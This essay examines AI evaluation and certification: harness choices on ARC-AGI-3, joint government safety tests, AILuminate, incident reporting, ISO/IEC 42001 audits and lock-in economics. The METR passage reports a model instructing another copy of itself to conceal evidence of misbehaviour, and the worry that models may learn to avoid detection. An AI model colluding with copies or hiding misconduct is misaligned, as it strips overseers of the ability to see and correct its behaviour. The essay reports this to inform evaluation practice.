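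The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserved the model's private reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, but this does not explain the gap. With reasoning set to "high", Astra scored 54.8 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. Even at "none", it scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter.

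OpenAI had complained about this effect before Astra came out. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of what it had already tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction in its own tests of Astra.

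Reporters then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was about 55 percentage points instead of 92.

Both harnesses are useful. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer supplies. The Provider Adapter result often matters more for deployment decisions, because a dangerous ability that depends on those features would still reach users. ARC Prize decided to report both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the two harnesses. As a single foundation that controls the test, ARC Prize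 could do this without a standards committee. When many organisations run the same test, they have to agree on what to disclose.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have been studying such choices through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was founded in November 2024 and brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises that the network has published. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024. An exercise on languages and cybersecurity followed in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the July exercise.

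*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests. Singapore's institute put the same requests to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The requests concerned violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Another language model marked the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and staff from the institutes then marked them independently.

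The models were somewhat less safe in most other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Agreement between the markers varied more. The language model used as a marker disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5 percent in four of the ten languages. They disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The reply suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The language model accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human marker did not.

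Translation also created problems. Canadian staff assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, which made some prompts useless. For example, a prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright, because the copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

Agents proved harder to mark than chatbots. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July exercise, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents and two others judged them. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The human markers found that one agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the other in about 23 percent. A laboratory that relied on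 an automatic judge could easily misjudge a gap of that size between agents.

Some of these disagreements were clear mistakes by the judges, which in one case classed a transfer of money from stolen accounts as harmless. Others came from unclear rules. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, human markers failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The institutes also found tasks on which reasonable people could differ, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. They recommended agreeing before the test on what counts as a pass for such tasks.

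In the UK-led cybersecurity part of the July exercise, institutes from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench, and changed one technical setting at a time. The choice of puzzles made the biggest difference. With the same settings, one model succeeded in 67.5 percent of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5 percent on Cybench. A developer could make the same model look skilled at hacking or nearly harmless by choosing which result to publish.

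Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, which makes a model's output more random, cut one model's average Intercode score by about 39 percent but affected the other model much less. The institutes found no significant overall effect from changing the prompts, but Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) warn in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that such changes can alter benchmark results considerably. The settings that matter therefore seem to vary between models and tests, which is a good reason to report all of them.

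Laboratories can also report different results from the same test if they combine repeated attempts differently. On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. If a model solves a task in three of ten attempts, one laboratory might record a 30 percent success rate while another records the task as solved. Both methods are legitimate, but readers need to know which one the laboratory used.

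These exercises show how much a result can change when testers alter one choice. They are weaker evidence on whether independent laboratories would reach the same result, because Singapore ran most of the language and fraud tests and the other institutes mainly translated and marked. The exercises have still helped the network move towards common advice. NIST (2026) describes a "preliminary consensus" on automated testing from a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and in July 2026 the network published a best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is guidance from a group of governments, not a technical standard, although a committee could later use it to write one.

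### AILuminate as a common safety test

The benchmark AILuminate goes beyond advice and offers a complete test for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons, a non-profit best known for measuring the speed of AI systems, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. Version 1.0 covers 12 categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
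- intellectual property, privacy and defamation
- hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law

The tester sends the chatbot prompts designed to draw out a dangerous or undesirable answer in each category. Several language models trained for the purpose classify each answer by whether it breaks the benchmark's written rules, and people check a small share of the classifications. The chatbot receives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, so a company building a health service can look at the grade for specialised advice. MLCommons provides practice prompts but keeps another set hidden, which makes it harder for developers to train their systems on the test.

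AILuminate shows that competitors can agree on a fairly detailed safety test. Its working group was open to anyone and chose the hazards by consensus. Its authors include employees of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, but none is listed as affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic. Agreement was easier because a low grade does not by itself stop a company from releasing its chatbot.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's limits. Version 1.0 tests only one prompt and one reply at a time, so it misses dangers that develop over a long conversation. It supports only US English and applies the same rules everywhere. The Cantonese tests took their copyright prompts from AILuminate, and the trouble with Canadian law shows what can go wrong when testers use such prompts in another country. The automatic marking is also uncertain, and Ghosh and colleagues caution that no evaluation can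 guarantee safety.

Developers who share a test with limits like these will all miss the same faults. Every developer's chatbot could earn a top grade even if it refuses a dangerous request at first but gives in after ten polite repetitions. If any one test has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular fault, five laboratories that share a test have a 20 percent chance of all missing it. If they use five independent tests, the chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. The actual benefit would be smaller, because laboratories borrow from one another and their tests are seldom independent.

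Errors spread in the same way. The instructions for one Intercode task called for a file named "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail, and it would affect any laboratory that used the task without correcting it. The best answer to the objection is to standardise a minimum set of tests and the way laboratories report results, and to encourage each laboratory to add its own tests. These additional tests help other laboratories only if the laboratory that finds a fault tells them about it.

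### Reporting incidents and hazards

A common reporting form could make that exchange easier. On the February panel, Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI policy for the Singapore government, said incident reporting should be among the first subjects to standardise, along with testing and what developers disclose. The 2024 NIST plan summarised in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* listed incident response and recovery plans as urgent and ready for standardisation.

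A useful reporting form would separate incidents, in which something went wrong, from hazards, which could cause harm but have not yet done so. It would also record the model's version, what it had permission to do, what it did and how much people had used it. Suppose one laboratory reports 3 incidents in a million sessions and another reports 30 in 100 million. Readers who saw only the number of incidents would think the second laboratory was doing worse, although its rate is ten times lower.

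The METR evaluation illustrates what laboratories could learn from each other. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Other developers would want to check their own models for this. But OpenAI shared the information under a non-disclosure agreement and had the right to review what METR published, so other developers would learn only what the two organisations chose to make public.

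A laboratory that monitors its models closely will find more incidents, so comparing incident counts alone would reward laboratories for not looking. METR took the incidents that OpenAI reported as a reassuring sign about the company's monitoring. It added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A reporting form therefore has to record how a laboratory looked for problems as well as what it found.

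### Trust between rival laboratories

The larger claim is that common standards make rivals trust each other more. Cihon hoped that a modest first agreement would lead to others and that trust would discourage a race. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* makes a similar argument about the United States and China, and suggests that shared standards for management and incident response could build trust between them.

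For common standards to help developers work together, a laboratory would have to become more willing to rely on a rival's word, or to share sensitive information with it, because both followed the same standard. The best evidence would be a comparison of what laboratories shared before and after adopting one. Supporters instead offer mostly statements of purpose, which often don't concern trust between competitors. On the February panel, two speakers gave other sensible reasons to want standards. Esther Tetruashvily of OpenAI spoke about giving customers confidence, and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said the company's main aim was to comply with regulation, some of which refers to standards that do not exist yet.

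In 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading AI developers, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This cooperation on sensitive matters came before formal standards and did not depend on them. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told the panel that developers had begun to converge on best practices, which he now wanted to turn into standards.

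Critics can reasonably conclude that developers don't need formal standards to cooperate. METR and OpenAI used a contract, ARC Prize used a label, and the Forum's members made an agreement among themselves. These arrangements are quick, but they mostly serve the organisations that make them. Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm argued on the panel that open standards let smaller companies use common methods without developing their own. A formal standard may therefore be more useful for extending cooperation to newcomers than for starting it among the largest laboratories.

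There is even less evidence that common tests slow a race between developers, and some could speed it up, because a leading score on a shared capability test helps sell a product. OpenAI, for example, advertised GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent score on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched the model. Safety grades might direct some of that competition towards safety if customers cared about them as much as they care about capability.

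Trust also depends on facts that a shared test cannot reveal. A laboratory that considers slowing down for safety needs to know whether its rivals will slow down too. A common test could help it check a rival's claims about a finished model, but would not show whether the rival was already training a more powerful one.

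## What certification to a standard shows about safety

Most AI developers that want a certificate seek one for ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. A certificate shows that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way. There is little direct evidence on whether certified AI companies cause less harm than others. Studies of older industries suggest that certification can make firms safer, but that the effect depends heavily on what auditors measure, who pays them and what happens to firms that fail an audit.

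### What the company must have in place

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems. It requires them to run an AI management system, a set of policies, roles and routines for their AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must identify risks, decide how to treat them and assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society. They must also keep records, audit their own work and correct any problems they find. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, information for users and dealings with suppliers. The organisation selects the controls it needs and justifies its choices, including any omissions, in a statement of applicability.

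Suppose a company sells a program that summarises patients' records for doctors. To meet the standard, the company would have to recognise that a summary might leave out a drug allergy, put someone in charge of that risk, decide how to test for it and keep the results. But the standard sets no limit on how often a summary may leave out an allergy. One company might accept one such omission in every 10,000 summaries, and another might accept one in every 100. Both could conform if they had set their limits through a proper process and kept to them.

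*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, also notes that ISO/IEC 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no benchmarks. The standard doesn't mention hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Its closest provision is a control on verification and validation, under which organisations define and document their own measures.

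### What the auditor inspects

A certification audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents to judge whether it is ready. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow the documented procedures. At the medical software company, they might pick a few recent releases and check that someone tested each one for missing allergies and dealt with any failures. They would read the company's test reports, but the standard does not require them to run the program on new patient records. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Certificates run for three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page.

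IEC (2025) classes certification as third-party conformity assessment, meaning that the certifier is independent of both the company and its customers. An accreditation body supervises the certifier. According to the *ISO 42001 FAQs* from Amazon's cloud business (AWS), Schellman Compliance certified AWS, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Schellman. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, so the certificate is valid in every country with a member.

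Certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of these rules. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, and the team as a whole must have knowledge of the kinds of AI in the audit, such as image recognition or fraud detection. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously affected people to the relevant part of the management system.

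These rules keep auditors from judging their own advice. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, so a strict certifier risks losing business to a lenient one. To address this, the checklist requires the certifier to examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

The certifier's liability is also narrow. The certifier must have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to its clients' revenue to cover injury, property damage and financial loss. According to a note in the checklist, this covers damage resulting from a client's failure to meet its organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. A patient harmed by a bad summary from a company that met those duties would not be covered.

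AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft had all announced certifications before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Their auditors had general rules to follow, but no finished standard on what an AI auditor should know.

### One company's certificate

Automation Anywhere, a Californian software company, sells programs that automate office work, including AI agents. The *Certificate of Registration* (2025) records that the certifier A-LIGN certified the company's AI management system on 21 October 2025 and that the certificate expires three years later.

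The certificate's wide scope covers the management system behind all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers. These products use the company's own models and outside language models accessed through services such as Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex and AWS Bedrock. The scope also includes staff from engineering, customer support, legal, procurement and human resources, and lists the San Jose headquarters as the location. The certificate gives the version and date of the statement of applicability but does not reproduce it, so a customer who wants to know which controls the company left out has to ask for that document.

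The certificate contains no test results, error rates or model versions. The company could replace the language model behind one of its agents with one that behaves quite differently, and the certificate's wording would still be accurate. A-LIGN states in the small print that the certificate "shall in no way imply that the organization's products, processes or services" are certified, and it forbids using the certification mark on products.

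There is a good argument for certifying the organisation instead of the model. Some experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought a certificate for a language model might soon lose its value, because the models change constantly. A company's procedures change more slowly, and good ones should catch some of the problems a new model brings. But the buyer then has to trust that the procedures work, because the certificate contains no evidence about their results.

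Company announcements do not always make clear that the certification applies to a management process rather than a product. Bell (2025) announced in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* that two Microsoft products had attained the certification. AWS states more exactly that its certificate covers its AI management process for a specified set of services, and that customers who build on those services do not become certified as a result.

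Anthropic (2025) described its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued by Schellman, as independent validation of its framework for managing risk, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic had procedures for testing and monitoring its models. It does not show that Schellman verified how those models behave, although a reader could take the quoted words to mean that.

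### How many companies have certificates

Several large companies have been certified to the standard. AWS announced accredited certification in November 2024 for four services, including its model platform Bedrock, and was the first major cloud provider to do so, according to its security blog. Anthropic followed in January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier laboratories to be certified. Microsoft announced its certification in March 2025, and Salesforce has one that covers its agent product, Agentforce.

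OpenAI does not appear to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists audits against security and privacy standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't mention it either. This is weak evidence about the company's safety, because a developer can have good procedures without paying anyone to certify them.

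Nobody knows the overall rate of adoption. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of which organisations use which standards. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* is public but covers only Schellman's clients. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that Anthropic has a certification but does not give its scope. Adoption may grow in Europe, where the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), now publishes the text as a European standard. However, the EU's AI Act relies on a different standard, EN 18286, for quality management.

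Researchers cannot compare certified and uncertified developers because they lack a list of certified companies and a consistent record of incidents. Audits do not supply this information. For example, AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings, meaning that the auditors recorded no departures from the standard. This result does not show how often the services harmed anyone.

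### Whether certificates make firms safer or safer firms seek certificates

Even with good records, simply comparing certified firms with others could mislead, because careful firms may be more likely to apply. Suppose that firms which later seek a certificate start with 6 injuries per 100 workers a year, while other firms start with 10. Five years later the figures are 5 and 9. The later figures alone show 44 percent fewer injuries at the certified firms. But injuries fell by the same amount in both groups, so the whole gap may come from selection, meaning that the firms that applied were already safer.

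One company's record cannot show whether a standard works. A certified developer that has a serious incident might have had two without the standard, and one that has none might have been just as careful without a certificate. Researchers need to compare large groups of certified and uncertified firms and see how each group changes over time.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. ISO 9001 is the best-known standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shares its basic structure. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. The safety results were weaker. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but their total injury costs did not.

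ISO 9001 is about product quality, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising. But the study shows that companies can have good commercial reasons to keep paying for a certificate while the harm they cause hardly changes.

A standard written for safety had better results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries, but certification also led to about 20 percent fewer cases of injury and illness.

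This is the most encouraging result for supporters of ISO/IEC 42001. OHSAS 18001 was also a management-system standard, set no maximum injury rate, and let clients choose and pay their own auditors. But the study was not a randomised trial. A firm may seek a certificate just when new managers decide to take safety seriously, and their other decisions could account for some of the improvement. Injuries are also easier to count than most harms from AI, because factory managers usually hear about them. A software company may never learn that its product left an allergy out of a summary.

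The chemical industry is a less encouraging case. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main US industry association introduced Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside audits and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

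King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data on toxic emissions from more than 3,000 US facilities between 1987 and 1996. They found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than other firms. Heavier polluters were also more likely to join, the opposite of the selection in the OHSAS study, so a buyer who treated membership as a sign of a cleaner firm would have been wrong on average. A programme that demands little can attract the firms that most need a better reputation.

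### Auditors whom the client does not choose

The strongest evidence on auditing comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India that required some factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports on this two-year experiment, which the researchers conducted with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants.

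About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. To change the auditors' incentives at the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams repeated the measurements at some of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

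Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did, so auditors had falsely reported compliance for at least 52 percent of plants. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant.

The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much pollution varies between plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about 42nd out of 100, with the cleanest plant first. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of being ordered to close by the regulator.

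Plants were randomly assigned to the new system, so selection cannot explain the difference. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. It also concerned a physical quantity that a second team could remeasure. An AI auditor who reviews procedures has a vaguer task, and proving a favourable report false would be harder.

### Cars built for the crash test

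Testing the product directly avoids some of these problems, but manufacturers can then design for the test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by car insurers, has crash-tested new cars since 1995. In its original frontal test, 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Manufacturers improved their designs until nearly all new cars earned the top rating.

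People continued to die in frontal crashes, so the institute investigated why. In 2009 it found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of top-rated cars involved only a small part of the car's front, as can happen when a car clips a tree or a pole. The structures that absorb energy were mostly towards the middle, so the object missed them and pushed the wheel back towards the driver.

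In 2012 the institute introduced a small-overlap test, in which only 25 percent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all mid-sized luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the top two ratings, and four earned the lowest. Their makers had plenty of money and skill but had used them mainly on the types of crash covered by existing tests.

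The manufacturers then redesigned their cars, but some made only very narrow changes. In 2016 the institute retested seven small SUVs that had top ratings in the new test, this time on the passenger's side. Only one performed well enough for a top rating on that side too. The institute added a passenger-side rating the following year.

The original test still did a lot of good. The institute estimates that a driver in a car with the test's top rating is 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car with the lowest. Protection improved most in crashes like the one in the test, which the institute learned because it kept comparing its ratings with deaths and injuries on the road. A chatbot benchmark could improve safety in the same way, but only if someone keeps comparing its scores with the harm that chatbots cause in use.

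ISO/IEC 42001 certification gives companies no score to design for, but there is an equivalent risk that a company produces the records its auditors want while its engineers work as before. This is hard to detect from records alone, so an auditor would have to compare the records with what the engineers do and how their systems perform.

### How AI certification compares

The better results all involved a measurable outcome, such as injuries, pollution or the damage to a car and a crash dummy. AI certification is weakest here because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that a company monitors its systems, but has no agreed measure of harm to compare from year to year. Laboratories might one day share incident reports, which could supply such a measure if they recorded how much people used each system.

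Auditors in AI certification are about as independent as they were under OHSAS 18001, and less independent than under Gujarat's reformed system. They face strict rules against consulting, but the client still picks them. The OHSAS result suggests that certification can still be useful under this arrangement. Gujarat's experience before the reform shows that it can also fail badly when a truthful report would be expensive for the client, as it might be for an AI developer close to a major release.

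Certification carries only mild sanctions. NABCB's checklist gives the certifier authority to refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. But ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and a company that loses its certificate can keep selling the same product unless a customer, insurer or regulator requires one. These sanctions go further than anything Responsible Care had in its early years, but they are far weaker than a regulator's power to close a factory.

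Governments or large buyers could strengthen the audits without rewriting the standard. They could assign certifiers from a common pool, pay them from a shared fund and have a second team repeat some of the audits. They could also test whether certification reduces incidents. If more companies applied for a subsidised audit than the auditors could handle, a lottery could decide who went first, and researchers could compare incidents at the companies audited first with those at the companies still waiting. There are too few leading laboratories for such a trial, but there may be enough companies among the thousands that build products on the laboratories' models.

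### What insurers need from a standard

Insurers have a direct interest in what certification shows about safety, because they pay when a policyholder's system causes damage. Trout and colleagues argue that a risk-management standard must reduce harm to be credible, and that insurers should therefore help shape standards for AI agents. A credible certificate would let an insurer sort applications quickly. The insurer could also make the certificate a condition of the policy, so a company might lose its cover if its certificate lapsed, as can already happen with the security standard ISO/IEC 27001.

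For these purposes, Trout and colleagues prefer a performance-based standard, which grants a certificate only to systems that reach certain scores in tests. They compare it to asking how quickly a car can stop instead of whether it has brakes. Their comparison of four standards and frameworks shows how far apart the current approaches are:

| Standard or framework | Certificate available | Required test scores | Treatment of hallucinations | Revision |
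|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | None | Not mentioned; companies define their own checks | Every few years |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No | None | Names the risk and recommends safeguards | Every few years |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | None | General control on invalid output | Unknown |
| AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Yes | Yes, in outside tests | Prescribes specific safeguards | Quarterly |

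Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. They also acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than ISO/IEC 42001 and that its requirements keep changing. ISO/IEC 42001 suits many more kinds of organisation and needs revision less often because it prescribes so little. A required score gives an insurer more information than a list of procedures does, but the crash tests show that companies may then improve only what the test covers. Comparing the standards' texts cannot show whether holders of either certificate cause less harm.

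The main precedent in the report is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which US property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. UL tests products against its own standards. Retailers and insurers came to expect its mark, and building codes later required certified products. In 1996, for example, UL introduced a standard for devices that cut off the current when they detect dangerous sparking. The US electrical code began requiring the devices in 1999. Government engineers had estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires.

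Trout and colleagues present this as a case of standards saving lives. Home fires involving electrical failure fell roughly 27 percent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. But this compares only two years and has no control group. Wiring, appliances and smoking habits may also have changed over those 23 years, so the figures are compatible with either a large or a small effect from the devices. The OHSAS study is better evidence, though its subject is further from product testing.

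Insurers' incentives are also too weak to support the argument. Standalone AI policies currently pay out at most $50 million, so an insurer has little financial reason to prevent losses above that limit. Many insurers are excluding AI from their policies altogether. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to check whether a certificate reduces it.

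Insurers that offer cover could produce the missing evidence. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents that draws on policyholders' private records as well as public reports. If insurers also recorded which policyholders were certified, to which standard and from what date, researchers could compare losses before and after certification, much as Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel did with injuries.

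## How a standard can fix immature practice in place

Many companies would keep their certificates for years even if insurers found that certified companies caused as much damage as uncertified ones, because their contracts and staff training would depend on certification. Opponents of early AI standards expect this kind of lock-in to be common. They argue that committees are writing down practices whose worth nobody knows yet, and that developers will find these practices too hard to abandon when something better appears. The theory behind this worry is sound, and there are real cases. But lock-in is much stronger for some kinds of standard than for others, and companies also get stuck with practices that no committee approved.

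### How lock-in builds up

Suppose a committee writes a test of 1,000 separate questions to check whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice. Nobody knows yet whether a good score predicts fewer injuries, but the experts can agree on the test because most of them have used similar ones.

Software companies then sell tools that run the test, auditors take courses in it, and hospitals write a minimum score into their contracts. These decisions are sensible, but each makes the test harder to abandon and none improves it.

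Legal liability can further discourage developers from departing from a standard. If a patient is injured, a developer that used a different test has to persuade the court that its test was at least as good as the standard one. Using the standard test is therefore legally safer, even if every engineer in the company prefers the alternative.

Now suppose researchers discover that most of the harmful advice comes late in long conversations, which the test leaves out. The committee has to seek consensus again to revise the test. Many of its members will have built tools, courses or compliance departments around the old test, and large firms can afford to send the most experts. These members could slow the revision down even in good faith, because they know better than anyone what it would cost.

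Standards bodies try to avoid this problem by waiting until a field has settled, but a committee's agenda can also become hard to change. According to Hallensleben, SC 42 set up most of its work programme between 2018 and 2021, and in early 2025 its experts were still so busy with those projects that they had given generative AI little attention.

### Typewriters and increasing returns

The best-known account of lock-in concerns the typewriter. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine because its metal typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finalized the layout, now called QWERTY. By the 1890s, rival machines had no typebars and did not need this layout, but their makers still began to offer it between 1895 and 1905.

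David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, attributes QWERTY's dominance to the spread of touch typing, which teachers had developed for Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, while retraining typists was hard, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David concludes that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

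David names three conditions for this result: parts that have to fit together, advantages that grow with the number of users, and investments that people cannot easily undo. AI testing meets all of them to some degree. The software that runs a test is easy to change, like the typewriter's keys, but trained auditors, signed contracts and years of comparable scores are harder to replace, like the typists' skill.

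Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put the idea into a mathematical model in which technologies improve as more people adopt them. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces an example with two technologies. The table gives the benefit to a new adopter, which depends on how many people have already adopted the same technology:

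| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Benefit from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first person to choose gets a benefit of 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. This makes A slightly better for the second person, while B still offers 4. Everyone who follows also chooses A, because it is the better option available to them at the time. After 90 people have chosen A, the next person gets 19, but would have got 31 if the others had all chosen B.

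The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people can often see such a trap coming. If B had an owner, the owner could sell it below cost at first and raise the price once it became popular. Suppose the benefits in the table rise evenly between the columns. If nobody has adopted A yet, the owner has to compensate the first 20 adopters of B, at a total cost of 63. If 50 people have already adopted A, the owner has to compensate 37, at a total cost of about 207. So it is much cheaper to prevent lock-in early than to undo it later.

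This remedy works less well for safety tests. Many are free to use, so anyone who paid developers to try a better test could not recover the money later. A government could pay instead, but it would need to know which test was better, and early on it may know no more than the committee does.

### Two developers and two tests

A smaller example shows what legal force adds. Two developers use an old test that is worth 2 to each. A better test, worth 3, becomes available. Each developer also gains 2 if both use the same test, because they can compare results. Suppose the law makes one of the tests worth an extra 1.5 to each developer who uses it, for instance because the regulator accepts its results without further questions.

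| Situation | No legal reward | 1.5 for the old test | 1.5 for the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old test | 4 each | 5.5 each | 4 each |
| One switches alone | Switcher 3, other 2 | Switcher 3, other 3.5 | Switcher 4.5, other 2 |
| Both use the new test | 5 each | 5 each | 6.5 each |

Without a legal reward, both developers would be better off if they switched to the new test together. But a developer who switches alone drops from 4 to 3, so neither wants to move first. If the law rewards the old test, both would drop from 5.5 to 5 by switching together. Any reward above 1 makes a joint switch worse for both. The table also leaves out effects on the public, so these figures give the developers no reason to consider any patient injuries the better test would prevent.

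The right-hand column shows a better outcome. When the law rewards the new test, a developer who switches alone gains, and the other soon follows. Giving a test legal force can therefore end lock-in as well as cause it, and much depends on how quickly lawmakers update the tests they recognise.

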